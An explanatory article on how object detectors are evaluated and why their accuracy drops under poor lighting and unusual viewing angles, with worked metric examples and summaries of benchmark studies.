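# Testing the Robustness of Object Detectors to Light and Viewing Angle, and the Role of Real-World Images

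## What a detector reports and how its answers are checked

An object detector is a computer program that finds and names the objects in a camera image. Cars use detectors to find pedestrians and other vehicles, and researchers are trying them on drone pictures to look for landmines. Nearly all current detectors are neural networks, which learn from example images. In each example, people have drawn a box around every object of interest and named it. Engineers call these boxes and names the ground truth. Developers train the detector on most of the examples and test it on the rest by comparing its boxes with the human ones.

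### From a street image to a list of boxes

A detector turns a photograph into a list. Each entry has a box (the coordinates of a rectangle in the image), a class name such as "car" or "person", and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For a photograph of a street with a parked car and three pedestrians, one of them half hidden behind the car, the list might contain a "car" at 0.94 and five boxes labelled "person": one around the first pedestrian at 0.88, one around the second at 0.71, another around the first at 0.64, one around a post box at 0.38, and one around the pedestrian behind the car at 0.12.

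Detectors produce many low-confidence boxes like the last one, and most of them are wrong, so engineers set a confidence threshold and discard every box below it. A threshold of 0.25 removes the box at 0.12. A system that acts on the output, such as a braking system, then receives no information about the third pedestrian.

The share of objects a detector misses depends heavily on the threshold, so a miss rate means little unless the threshold is given with it. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on street images from 31 European cities, with about 195,000 labelled pedestrians, and counted the share that each detector missed. YOLOv12-S, a small and fast general-purpose detector, missed 5.9% with no threshold, 19.8% at 0.25, 31.3% at 0.5 and 62.0% at 0.75. The miss rate of a Cascade R-CNN version trained specially on pedestrians rose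 only from 1.2% to 10.8% over the same range.

### Matching boxes to real objects

A detector's box rarely matches the human-drawn one exactly, so a test needs a rule for how close is close enough. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the ground-truth box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6. If the detector's box were 20 pixels too far to the right, the IoU would be 2,000 / 6,000, or about 0.33.

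Most tests require an IoU of 0.5. This rule became familiar through PASCAL VOC, a yearly competition that ran until 2012. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, 2009) explains that the organisers deliberately set the threshold low because the ground truth is itself inexact. For example, where to draw the box around a person with arms and legs spread is partly a matter of judgement. Under this rule, the first box above passes and the second fails. The second box counts as a false detection, and the pedestrian, left without a matching box, counts as a miss.

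The scoring software takes one class at a time and goes through its boxes from highest to lowest confidence. A box that overlaps an unmatched object well enough is a true positive. A box is a false positive if it fits no object or if a higher-scoring box has already been matched to its object, so five boxes on one object count as one true positive and four false positives. Objects left unmatched are misses, or false negatives. In the street image, with the threshold at 0.25, the "person" class has two true positives, two false positives (the duplicate and the post box) and one miss.

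Errors are counted separately for each class, so if a detector draws an accurate box around a pedestrian but labels it "bicycle", the result is a miss under "person" and a false positive under "bicycle". A confusion matrix, which tabulates true classes against reported ones, records both errors as a single entry.

Padilla, Netto and da Silva point out in *A Survey on Performance Metrics for Object-Detection Algorithms* that any image contains an infinite number of boxes that a detector should not report, so it makes no sense to count correct rejections as a fourth category. A detector therefore has no ordinary "percentage correct".

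### Precision, recall, miss rate and AP

Three ratios follow from the counts:

- Precision = true positives / all reported boxes.
- Recall = true positives / all real objects.
- Miss rate = misses / all real objects = 1 − recall.

For the pedestrians in the street image, precision is 2/4, recall is 2/3 and the miss rate is 1/3.

Lowering the threshold can only add boxes, so recall rises or stays put, while precision usually suffers. Padilla and colleagues work through a case with 15 real objects and 24 reported boxes (they accept an IoU of 0.3, to keep the example simple). Their list gives these results at three thresholds:

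| Lowest confidence kept | Boxes kept | Correct | Precision | Recall | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 2 | 67% | 13% | 87% |
| 50% | 13 | 5 | 38% | 33% | 67% |
| no threshold | 24 | 7 | 29% | 47% | 53% |

Average precision (AP) condenses the whole range of thresholds into one number. Going down the list box by box gives a precision and a recall after each box, and these pairs form a zigzag curve. To smooth it, the software takes, for each step up in recall, the best precision available at that recall or any higher one. It multiplies that precision by the size of the step and adds up the products. For the 24 boxes the sum is

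1 × 0.067 + 0.667 × 0.067 + 0.429 × 0.267 + 0.304 × 0.067 ≈ 0.246,

an AP of about 24.6%. An older recipe, which averages the precision at eleven fixed levels of recall, gives 26.8% for exactly the same boxes. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over all classes. The label mAP@50 means that the test required an IoU of 0.5; the stricter mAP@50:95 averages over ten IoU requirements from 0.5 to 0.95.

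AP is useful for ranking detectors in a competition but less useful for finding out where a detector fails. It covers all thresholds, while a detector in use runs at one, and it doesn't show which objects were missed. Everingham and colleagues note that AP penalises a method that finds only side views of cars, however precisely it finds them, but a reader who sees only the lower score cannot tell that the missed cars were the ones facing the camera. Some newer tests report other measures alongside AP. The benchmark *ContextShift* (2026) adds the change in misses, false detections and total boxes per image, which separates a detector that has stopped reporting things from one that has started reporting the wrong things.

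### Why a good test score can mislead

All these numbers describe only the test images, which usually come from the same collection as the training images. This is a serious limitation, because the test then lacks whatever the collection lacks. If a team photographs streets in one city in summer and splits the pictures at random, both halves show the same streets, come from the same camera and have about the same small share of night scenes. The VOC organisers had a mild version of this problem. They downloaded their 2007 photographs from Flickr in January, and because the site listed recent pictures first, the collection had an unusual number of Christmas trees. A random split would have put the trees in both halves, so nobody could have spotted the excess from the scores.

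Test rules can also exclude hard cases deliberately. VOC annotators marked an object as "difficult" when, for example, its small size or poor illumination made it hard to recognise, and the scoring ignored it. That was sensible in a contest whose organisers did not want nearly unrecognisable objects to dominate the results, but it excludes some of the objects that matter most for night driving.

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model learned from and those it is given in testing or use. Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of one in *SULAND_v2*. They trained 35 detector configurations to find two types of small landmine (inert or replica ones) in pictures from Italy, then tested each on held-back Italian images and on images from the United States. All 35 did worse on the American images. YOLOv12-S had the best mAP@50 on the Italian test, 0.908,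 but fell to 0.470 on the American one. RF-DETR-Large, a much bigger and slower model, fell only from 0.880 to 0.799, so the detector with the best Italian score was not the best choice for the American images.

The miss rates are more alarming than the mAP scores. At a threshold fixed on Italian images, the miss rate of YOLOv12-S rose from 15% to 60%. Another model, D-FINE-XLarge, missed 64% of the mines in the American images, but 98% of the boxes it reported were correct, so an operator who looked only at those boxes would have seen almost no mistakes.

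Part of a detector's apparent failure may come from errors in the ground truth. In the first release of the landmine data, the labels of the two mine types were swapped in the American images. When Lekhak and colleagues corrected the labels and rescored the same predictions from five YOLOv8 models, the mean mAP@50 rose from about 10% to 35%. The swapped labels had caused much of the original drop from the Italian score, although a large gap remained.

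The evidence suggests that a detector's own confidence is a poor warning that its accuracy has fallen. For *COCO-O*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 6,782 web images of the 80 object classes in COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, but in six unfamiliar forms: bad weather, paintings, handicrafts, cartoons, tattoos and sketches. Faster R-CNN, a widely used older detector, scored 37.4 mAP on COCO itself, 25.1 on the weather images and 16.4 on average over the six forms. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) used the same images to compare accuracy with measured uncertainty. On tattoos, the mAP of RT-DETRx fell by about 69%, yet its uncertainty, like that of YOLOv8x, rose only marginally. Tattoos are very different from a dark street, so the size of the effect may not carry over, but the result is still a reason to check detections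 against ground truth instead of trusting the confidence scores.

### Detectors and classifiers

Several of the best-known robustness experiments tested classifiers, which give one class name to a whole image and draw no boxes. In *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, Everingham, Eslami and colleagues distinguish between asking whether an image contains a car and asking where the cars are. The second question is harder and allows more kinds of error. A detector can put the box in the wrong place, report one car twice, or miss one of three pedestrians.

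Classifier results can therefore mislead in either direction. In the original tests of ObjectNet, a set of images of household objects in unusual positions and settings, classifiers scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet, the usual collection for training them. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, objected that the classifiers had been run on cluttered scenes with several objects in view. Borji drew a box around the named object in each image and ran six classifiers on the boxed part alone. Accuracy was around 20 to 30 points higher than on the full scenes, and for bananas it rose from 27% to 70%. Borji estimated that a gap of at least 15 points to ImageNet would remain. Clutter therefore explained a good part of the original drop, and the objects' unfamiliar appearance probably explained much of the rest.

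The two kinds of model are also linked more closely, because developers often build a detector on top of a network that has already learned to classify ImageNet. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) tested whether hardening a classifier against altered images also hardens the detector built on it. They used 15 synthetic corruptions, which are digital changes such as added noise or blur. Networks that had seen altered images during ImageNet training kept some of their advantage as detectors. But when the whole network was retrained for detection, the one that lost the least accuracy was a plain Swin Transformer, which has a different design and no special hardening. It lost less than the network that had held up best as a classifier.

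Transformers had gained a reputation for robustness in earlier work on classifiers, but Mao and colleagues did not find that advantage in DETR, a detector built around a transformer. Among older detectors, mAP on the unfamiliar images is roughly 0.45 times mAP on COCO. DETR scored 42.0 on COCO, so it should have reached about 18.9 on the unfamiliar images, but it reached only 17.1. Classifier experiments can suggest what to look for in detectors, but the detectors still need to be tested directly.

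### Conditions of the image and conditions of the object

Knowing only that a detector does worse "on other images" is little help in fixing it or deciding where to use it. The American landmine pictures differed from the Italian ones in terrain, vegetation, light, viewpoint and the look of the mines, and Lekhak and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot show how much each difference contributed to the drop in performance. They recommend test sets that vary one thing at a time. With either kind of test set, the tester needs a record of the conditions in each picture.

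Some conditions apply to the whole image, such as the light level, the weather, and the camera and its height above the ground. Others apply to a single object, such as which side of it is visible, how far away it is, and how much of it is hidden. One night photograph may show a pedestrian facing the camera from five metres away and another crossing the road at fifty. Khoshkdahan and colleagues recorded the direction each pedestrian faced, which joints and facial features were hidden, and the person's height in pixels, a rough stand-in for distance. Averaged over their detectors at a threshold of 0.25, the miss rate was about 21 points higher when a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, and about 5 points higher when an eye, ear or nose was hidden. The two kinds of condition overlap a little in practice, since a low sun can leave one pedestrian in glare and the next in shade.

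The distinction limits what a tester can measure. A tester can calculate both precision and miss rate for night images, because "night" applies to every box the detector reports in them, right or wrong. But "seen from the side" describes only real pedestrians, so the false detection on the post box can't be counted against any group of pedestrians. This mostly leaves the tester with miss rates for object conditions, which is why Khoshkdahan and colleagues compare their groups on miss rates alone.

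An overall score mixes these groups in whatever proportions the test images have. Suppose a detector misses 10% of pedestrians by day and 60% at night, and one test pedestrian in twenty appears at night. The overall miss rate is 0.95 × 10% + 0.05 × 60% = 12.5%, which looks only slightly worse than the daytime figure. Someone who saw only the overall rate could not tell that the detector misses most pedestrians at night.

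## How a change of light causes missed and false detections

A detector can miss a pedestrian at night because too little light reached the camera to record her outline. It can also miss a pedestrian whose outline is clear in the picture, because she looks unlike the daytime pedestrians in its training images. Only more light, a better camera or another kind of sensor will help with the first problem, but training on more night images may be enough to fix the second.

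### Photons and noise

Each pixel of a camera sensor collects photons, the particles of light, for as long as the shutter is open. Photons arrive at random moments, so two pixels that face the same grey wall collect slightly different numbers. Around an average of N photons, the count typically varies by about √N. The electronics that read the pixel add an error of their own, the read noise r, which is roughly the same in bright and dark scenes. The two errors are independent, so their squares add, and the signal-to-noise ratio is

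N / √(N + r²).

Suppose a pedestrian's coat reflects 5% less light than the wall behind her, and the read noise is 5. In daylight, with N = 10,000, the coat and the wall differ by 500 photons. The noise is √10,025, or about 100, so the difference across the edge is about 5 times the noise. At dusk, with N = 100, the difference is 5 photons and the noise is √125, or about 11.2. The difference is now only 0.45 times the noise, so it is almost impossible to tell from a single pixel whether it shows coat or wall.

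Averaging 100 neighbouring pixels along the edge cuts the noise tenfold and brings the edge back to about 4.5 units. A pedestrian close to the camera has hundreds of pixels along her outline, while a distant one may have only a few dozen. Low light should therefore hide small, distant and low-contrast objects first.

Objects that give off light are an exception. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) reports a detection rate for the flashing lights of emergency vehicles of above 91% by day and above 99% at night. The system also detected the lights consistently from farther away at night, at up to 60 metres compared with 40 metres by day.

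### Why camera settings cannot make up for missing light

The ISO setting controls how strongly the camera amplifies the signal after the sensor has collected its photons. Raising it brightens the picture but amplifies the noise too. With 16 times the amplification, the 5-photon difference at dusk becomes 80 units and the noise of 11.2 becomes 179, so the edge is still 0.45 noise units high. A higher ISO can reduce the effect of noise that arises after the amplifier, but this helps little, because even with no read noise at all the edge would be only 5/√100 = 0.5 noise units high. Amplification also pushes headlights and other bright areas to the maximum pixel value sooner, which wipes out the detail in them.

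A longer exposure collects more photons. Four times the exposure gives N = 400 and an edge of nearly one noise unit, but restoring the daytime value of 5 would take about a hundred times the exposure, and the pedestrian moves during that time. Suppose one metre at her distance covers 100 pixels, and she crosses the road at 1.5 metres per second. She moves 0.15 pixels in 1/1000 of a second, which is invisible, but 15 pixels in 1/10 of a second, which blurs her legs into the background. If the camera is on a moving car, the car's motion adds to the blur.

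A wider aperture lets in more light without a longer exposure, but it narrows the range of distances in focus, and most car cameras have a fixed aperture.

### Backlight, glare, shadow and coloured light

A pedestrian can also be poorly lit in a bright scene. When the sun is low behind her, the side facing the camera is in shade. If the camera exposes for the sky, she becomes a nearly black shape with few photons per pixel. If it exposes for her, the sky saturates and its light can spill over her outline.

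Glare makes edges harder to detect because the light it adds also adds noise. Some of the light from a headlamp scatters inside the lens and spreads over the picture as flare. Low sun also causes flare, and is a condition at issue in a US investigation of Tesla's driver-assistance software. Suppose flare adds 900 photons to every pixel of the dusk scene. The coat and the wall still differ by 5 photons, but the noise rises to √1,025, or about 32 photons, so the difference falls from 0.45 times the noise to 0.16 times.

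*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) measured how flare affects detectors. The team filmed a parked Honda Civic for 30 seconds with the front camera of a Tesla Model 3. Emergency lights on the Honda were off for the first half of the video and flashing for the second. The team ran four publicly available detectors on every frame. With the lights off, confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9. With the lights flashing, it fluctuated, falling below 0.4 in three of the detectors. A system with a confidence threshold of 0.5 would repeatedly lose and re-detect the car. The effect was mainly a problem in the dark. The team had no access to Tesla's detector, so the experiment cannot explain why Teslas on Autopilot had hit parked emergency vehicles in 16 documented cases.

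Hard shadows create edges that don't belong to any object. The edge of a shadow on a sunlit road often has far more contrast than the edge of a coat against a wall, so it can split the image of a pedestrian in two or form a person-shaped outline where nobody is standing.

Coloured light leaves some pixels with little signal, since each one measures only red, green or blue. Old orange sodium street lamps give off hardly any blue light, so the blue pixels record mostly noise and coats of different colours can look the same. When the camera multiplies the blue signal to correct the orange tint, it also amplifies the noise.

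### Processing in the camera and the network

The sensor's output, known as raw data, needs several more steps before it looks like a photograph. In the usual sequence, as described in *ILLRAW* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the camera reduces noise, fills in the two colours that each pixel did not measure, corrects the tint, brightens the dark tones and compresses the result into an ordinary colour image (the sRGB format). These steps are meant to produce a picture that people like to look at, and they discard some useful information. Noise reduction can also remove fine structure, particularly in dark areas and near overexposed ones, so the legs of a distant pedestrian may disappear with the noise.

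The detector's first layers respond to edges and textures, which later layers combine into parts and whole objects. Weak edges and unfamiliar grain tend to lower the confidence score, which can push a pedestrian below the detection threshold. *Deep Learning-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles* (Karbouj, Altenbuchner and Krüger, 2026) includes a photograph of a city street at night in which YOLOv5 missed two people standing in the middle of the road at a threshold of 0.8 but found both at 0.5. This is a single photograph, but it shows that a detector can miss a person whom the camera recorded well enough to be found at a lower threshold.

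### Telling lost information from an unfamiliar look

In ordinary night pictures the two causes come together, so a night-time miss rate cannot separate them. A tester can do so with a tripod and a scene that does not move. She photographs the scene at dusk with a long exposure, then darkens that picture digitally until it is as dim as a short exposure of the same scene. Both pictures are equally dark, but only the short exposure lacks photons. If the detector fails on both, the darkness itself is probably unfamiliar to it. If it fails only on the short exposure, noise is to blame. (ImageNet-ES, a photograph collection for testing classifiers, varies real light and camera settings in a similar way.)

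Noise, too, can cause misses simply because the detector wasn't trained on it, and retraining can test for this. If the same detector is retrained on noisy night images and then finds more objects in new ones, the information it needed was almost certainly in such images all along. If it still misses an object, the noise may have destroyed that information, or the training may have been inadequate.

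Human annotators usually draw the ground truth on the same dark images that the detector is tested on, so objects they cannot see are left out and the measured night-time miss rate is too low. Wang and colleagues found that their detector had picked out a traffic light in a dark area and some distant vehicles that the annotators had not marked. Ordinary scoring would count these correct boxes as false detections.

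### Tests in which misses rose and precision held

Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *A Synthetic-Driven Vision System for Assembly Step Recognition*, changed almost nothing but the light. Six people each assembled a metal vacuum pump four times under an overhead camera, twice with the light on and twice with it off, producing 53,569 images. The detector, a small YOLOv8 model, was trained only on computer-generated images. With the light off, recall fell from 85.3% to 65.7%, so the miss rate rose from about 15% to 34%. Precision fell only from 97.9% to 96.9%. The labels for the real images recorded which parts and tools were present but not where they were, so the test could not measure whether the detector placed its boxes correctly.

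Zhang and colleagues blame the poor visibility of the metal parts and shadows that hid their edges, which suggests that information was lost. Another of their experiments suggests an unfamiliar appearance can matter just as much. They trained a second version of the detector on pictures with fixed lighting instead of random lighting. The share of assembly steps that the whole system recognised correctly fell from 92.4% to 76.6%, and most of the drop came from the dim recordings. Both versions were tested on the same images, so the difference must come from the training. Even the version trained with random lighting, however, missed a third of the objects in dim light.

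Despite those misses, the system's step accuracy fell only slightly, from 93.3% with the light on to 91.5% with it off, partly because the system evaluates each step over ten frames and can tolerate a miss in two of them. A car approaching a pedestrian at speed may have less time to wait for a better frame.

Kim, Dumont and colleagues (2025) saw the same pattern outdoors in *MobileOcc*. They used the detector YOLOX and a tracking program to find pedestrians in recordings made for mobile robots, and checked 300 frames by hand. In crowded daytime frames, the system found 480 people, missed 6 who were visible and reported 5 who were not there, for a recall of 98.8% and a precision of 99.0%. In less crowded frames, recall was 99.5% and precision was 100%. At night, recall fell but precision remained high, and misses outnumbered false detections.

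The pattern makes sense for a detector with a fixed confidence threshold. Poor light lowers the confidence of many boxes, both correct and incorrect, so fewer of each pass the threshold. However, precision holds only if the dark scene does not contain new things that resemble the target objects.

### Night driving and the rise in false detections

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, an American driving dataset, and tested them on images of fog, rain, snow and night from ACDC, a Swiss driving dataset. Compared with clear daytime test images from BDD100K, mAP@50 fell by 0–3% in fog, 19–35% in rain, 16–24% in snow and 50–63% at night.

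The country and the cameras changed along with the weather, so these figures do not measure the effect of weather alone. The fog images serve as a rough control because they come from the same Swiss collection as the night images. The detectors' performance barely dropped on the fog images, so the change of collection is unlikely to explain most of the night-time drop.

The size of that drop is less certain. The mAP score weights four classes equally, but the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks among some 2,900 objects. AP for those two classes fell by 73–91%, against 22–34% for cars and 35–49% for pedestrians. If low light were the main cause, AP should have fallen least for large vehicles. Unfamiliar-looking buses and trucks, or chance in so small a sample, may explain a good part of the drop in mAP.

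For two of the detectors, Mahin and colleagues' figures for pedestrians and cars were as follows:

| Detector and class | Recall, clear day | Recall, night | Precision, clear day | Precision, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, pedestrians | 59.2% | 39.0% | 34.9% | 31.4% |
| DETR, pedestrians | 55.0% | 31.0% | 33.8% | 34.6% |
| Faster R-CNN, cars | 80.6% | 68.5% | 48.4% | 18.0% |
| DETR, cars | 76.2% | 61.0% | 40.5% | 18.1% |

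Pedestrian detection follows the same pattern as on the assembly line, with recall falling by a third or more and precision changing little. For cars, precision falls by more than half.

Some of that fall comes from the number of cars in the images. The clear images contain about 11 cars each and the night images about 4, so the same number of false boxes per image would give lower precision at night. Night also seems to produce extra false cars. The published counts imply that Faster R-CNN reported about 9.6 false cars per image on clear days and 12.8 at night, a rise of a third. Having fewer cars in the images doesn't seem to explain this rise, because the fog images have nearly as few cars as the night ones and the figure there was only 6.6.

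Headlights and their reflections seem the most likely causes of the false boxes, although Mahin and colleagues did not sort the boxes by cause. *ProvRain* (2025) describes a system for finding vehicles on rainy nights. One network marks everything that looks like a vehicle light, and another sorts the marks into headlights, tail lights and artefacts, to remove false detections from roadside lights, reflective signs and background clutter. Karbouj and colleagues also report "phantom" pedestrians from Faster R-CNN in low light, but they looked at only a handful of example images.

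Confidence scores were a better guide to these errors for some detectors than for others. Mahin and colleagues calculated the average gap between each detector's confidence and the share of its boxes that were correct, a measure that does not count missed objects. Between clear days and night, the gap widened from 0.44 to 0.58 for DETR but shrank from 0.021 to 0.014 for YOLO11m.

### Detection from raw sensor data

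If the camera's processing discards useful information, a detector might do better with the raw data. *Dark-ISP* (2025) argues for raw data in low light because processed images have lost information and contain compounded noise. Wang and colleagues tested the idea on AODRaw, a set of 7,785 raw images taken in daylight, low light, rain and fog. The detector Cascade R-CNN scored 18.4 mAP on processed images and 18.1 on raw data. With an added input stage that treats bright and dark areas differently, it scored 23.3 on raw data. For the low-light images alone, the three scores were 16.1, 16.7 and 20.9.

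The sensor had evidently recorded information that the detector could not get from the processed images. But the adapted detector improved even more in normal light, from 21.0 to 26.7, so the method's benefit is not specific to the dark.

Results for raw data without such an adaptation vary widely. In the same experiments, switching to raw input alone raised the score of the detector Deformable DETR from 16.6 to 20.5. *Spatial-Frequency Aware for Object Detection in RAW Image* (2025) reports 14.3 mAP for plain raw data on the night images of NOD-Nikon, more than 11 points below the score for processed images.

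Unfamiliarity is again one likely reason. Detectors usually start from networks trained on processed photographs, whereas the values in a raw image fall mostly within a narrow, dark range. *ReRAW* (2025) addressed this by converting a large collection of ordinary labelled photographs into synthetic raw images. Three detectors trained on both these and real raw images outperformed versions given the usual training on processed photographs, on both a daytime and a night-time dataset.

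Raw data improves detection less in very dark scenes. It can preserve information that the camera's processing would discard, but it can't make up for light that never reached the sensor. *RAWild* (2026) identifies the low signal-to-noise ratio as the main obstacle in LOD, a dataset of very dark scenes. On LOD, *SimROD* (2025) reports 25.6 mAP for processed images and 26.7 for raw data with its best adaptation.

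### Brightening the picture first

Low-light enhancement, which brightens and cleans a dark picture with software, has the same limit. It can only put the recorded information into a form the detector handles better, and it may add convincing detail that was never in the scene.

Making a picture look better to people does not necessarily help a detector. *A review of advancements in low-light image enhancement using deep learning* (2025) found that supervised enhancers, which learn from reference pictures, score well on image quality but do poorly as a first step for detection, and that methods that need no reference pictures do better. Feldman and colleagues similarly found that software that removes flare raised the standard image-quality scores but did not significantly improve detection.

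Enhancement can also turn misses into false detections. In an example from Wang and colleagues, two methods brightened a dark street scene and made objects in the dark areas easier to recognise, but the detector then reported trees as traffic cones and vehicles that were not there. *Towards Perfection* (2025) shows a crumpled piece of paper that a detector labelled as a cat after each of three enhancement methods was applied. The study promotes a competing method, so its examples are unlikely to be a random sample.

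Enhancing dark images works best when the detector is trained on the enhanced images. Brightened images may differ as much as dark ones from the well-lit photographs a detector was trained on. For this reason, several systems described in *AMIEOD* (2026) train the enhancer and the detector together. In *Striving for Faster and Better* (2025), an enhancer combined with fine-tuning improved the detection of faces in the dark by more than 13.2% over the baseline, though some of the gain may come from the fine-tuning.

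The realism of the enhancer's own training images also seems to matter. *Towards Realistic Low-Light Image Enhancement via ISP Driven Data Modeling* (2025) compared enhancers on ExDark, a set of 7,363 low-light photographs, and fine-tuned a YOLOv5 detector on the output of each. A simple enhancer trained on images with noise simulated at the raw stage did better than one trained on images with noise added after processing.

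Enhancement can help detectors as well as human viewers, but an operator who adds it to an existing detector should repeat the night test and count both misses and false detections.

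## How a change of viewing angle causes missed and false detections

A new viewing angle can make a detector fail in the same two ways as poor light. It can remove information from the image by hiding the parts that identify an object or showing them with too few pixels. It can also leave plenty of information in the image, but in a form the detector was not trained on. A pedestrian seen from directly overhead usually presents both problems, since the image doesn't show her legs or face and few training photographs show people from above.

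### Azimuth, elevation, roll and distance

For a camera pointed at a parked car, azimuth is the camera's direction around the car, with 0° at the front, 90° at the side and 180° behind. Elevation is the camera's angle above the horizontal, from 0° at the height of the car to 90° directly overhead. Roll is the camera's rotation around its line of sight, so if the camera is held on its side, a car seen from the side appears to stand on its nose or tail. Distance is measured from the camera to the car.

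The viewing angle can also change because the object moves while the camera stays still. In a roadside camera's image, a car lying on its roof looks much like an upright car photographed with the camera upside down.

Roll only rotates the image (an "in-plane" rotation). Changing the azimuth or elevation reveals some surfaces and hides others (an "out-of-plane" rotation), which rotating the image cannot reproduce.

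### What the camera records from a new angle

For a simple pinhole camera, an object's height in the picture is

pixel height = fH / Z,

where f is the focal length in pixels, H is the object's real height and Z is its distance. With f = 1,000, a person 1.7 m tall at 50 m spans 1,000 × 1.7 / 50 = 34 pixels.

If the camera rises until it points down at her at 60°, still from 50 m away, her upright body appears at half its full height (cos 60° = 0.5) and spans about 17 pixels, ignoring the depth of her body. From directly overhead, only her head and shoulders are visible, about 10 pixels across.

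The same position error also lowers the IoU more when the box is smaller. Suppose a detector draws a box of the right size but 6 pixels too low. For the 34-pixel person, the IoU is 28/40 = 0.70, which passes the usual threshold of 0.5. For the 17-pixel person, it is 11/23 = 0.48, so the box counts as a false detection and the person counts as missed.

The shape of the box changes too. At 50 m, a car 4.5 m long, 1.8 m wide and 1.5 m tall measures about 90 × 30 pixels from the side, 36 × 30 from the front and 90 × 36 from above. If the car sits diagonally in an overhead picture, an ordinary upright box around it is a square 89 pixels wide, and the car fills only 41% of it. Some detectors for drone pictures therefore draw rotated boxes.

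Solid objects also hide parts of themselves, which engineers call self-occlusion. A car hides its doors when seen from the front, and its wheels and number plates when seen from above. An overhead view hides most of a pedestrian's legs, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that detectors missed far more pedestrians when a hip, knee or ankle was out of sight.

At extreme angles, such as when a camera looks at a painting edge-on, the image contains almost no useful information about the object. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) examined nine foundation models (large general-purpose networks that developers use to build other systems) and found that their internal descriptions of an object become unstable at such angles.

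### Why training photographs favour a few views

Adults with handheld cameras take most of the photographs on the web, and they usually pick a side that shows the object well. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Toybox Dataset of Egocentric Visual Object Transformations* that a web collection might show a thousand different giraffes, but mostly from a few conventional angles. Deitke, Schwenk and colleagues (2022) note in *Objaverse* that hardly anyone would photograph a television while crouching on the floor behind it.

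Even drone collections contain few views from straight above. To build *TDBench*, a test of how well AI models understand top-down images, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reviewed 8,629 pictures from the drone dataset VisDrone and judged only 595 of them, about 7%, to be top-down.

### What a network can work out about views it has not seen

A photograph of the front of a lorry does not show whether there is a ladder on the back. A network can infer some of the missing detail by analogy. If it has learned how several cars change in appearance from front to side, part of that knowledge may carry over to a car it has seen only from the front.

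Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations*, tested how far such analogies hold. They rendered 15,000 street scenes containing five car models and divided the azimuths from 0° to 90° into five ranges, giving 25 combinations of model and view. They kept five combinations out of training, with each model and each view appearing in exactly one of them. They trained networks on increasing numbers of the other 20 combinations but kept the total number of images constant, so using more combinations meant fewer images of each. The networks had to name both the car model and the view, and the score combined the two accuracies.

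Networks trained on a wider variety of combinations did much better on unseen combinations and somewhat worse on familiar ones. The same happened with real photographs of toy vehicles on a turntable. A developer who tests only on familiar views could therefore reject the training set that would work better in use.

Madan and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the networks. A useful artificial neuron for naming cars responds to one model and ignores the viewing angle. They measured the two properties as

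- selectivity S = (a − b) / (a + b), where a is the neuron's average response to its favourite model and b its average response to the others;
- invariance I = 1 − (highest − lowest response to the favourite model across the views).

The combined score is √(S × I). A neuron with a = 0.8, b = 0.2 and responses between 0.7 and 0.9 across views has S = 0.6, I = 0.8 and a combined score of 0.69. These scores rose with training variety, as did accuracy on unseen combinations. This correlation fits the proposed explanation but cannot prove it.

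Each held-out view in these experiments had still appeared in training with other car models. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) ran a harder test in *Strike (with) a Pose*. They retrained the classifier AlexNet on computer-made images of 30 objects in poses that had caused errors. On new random poses of the same 30 objects, its error rate fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. On seven other objects of the same kinds, it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%, so the network had learned little about rotation in general.

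Training on more objects may help as much as training on more views. In the Toybox experiments, a network trained on 1,100 images per category had an error rate of 60.6% when each category's images showed one toy and 21.4% when they showed 30. With 12 toys per category, raising the number of images of each toy from one to 40 cut the error rate only from 33.0% to 24.8%, even though the total number of images also grew. However, the test images were ordinary ImageNet photographs, so the results are weak evidence about unusual angles.

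### Rotation tests with computer-made objects

Alcorn and colleagues' main experiment made the problem of unusual poses widely known. They bought detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, including a school bus and a fire truck, and tested the classifier Inception-v3 on rendered images of them. It classified 83% of the images correctly when the objects were shown in common views. When a program chose the rotation, position and distance at random, its median accuracy across the 30 objects was 3.09%.

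Random distances also contributed to that drop by making many of the objects small, and the correct answers came mostly from close-ups. In a second experiment, Alcorn and colleagues isolated the effect of each angle. They started from poses that the classifier had recognised, changed one angle at a time and recorded the smallest change that produced an error. This change was typically 10.3° for turning the object left or right, 8.0° for tipping it forwards or backwards and 9.2° for tipping it sideways.

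The wrong answers were so varied that the 30 objects together received 990 of the 1,000 ImageNet class names. A detector that made such errors would produce both misses and false detections.

Alcorn and colleagues tested one detector, YOLOv3, on the 13 of their objects whose classes appear in both ImageNet and COCO. YOLOv3 got 75.5% of the poses wrong that Inception-v3 had misclassified with at least 90% confidence. This is good evidence that the problem extends to detectors, but 75.5% is not a miss rate for random poses, because Inception-v3 had already misclassified every pose in the test.

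*Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) repeated the idea with 38 newer classifiers and better control of object size. Each of 17 objects was rotated around one axis at a time. Compared with nearly upright objects, accuracy fell by 29.5 percentage points on average, and by 14.5 points for the best network, which was trained on 300 million images. Accuracy was lowest at around 90°. Some networks had been trained on rotated pictures. They were very robust when the whole picture turned, but less so when the object itself turned to show another side.

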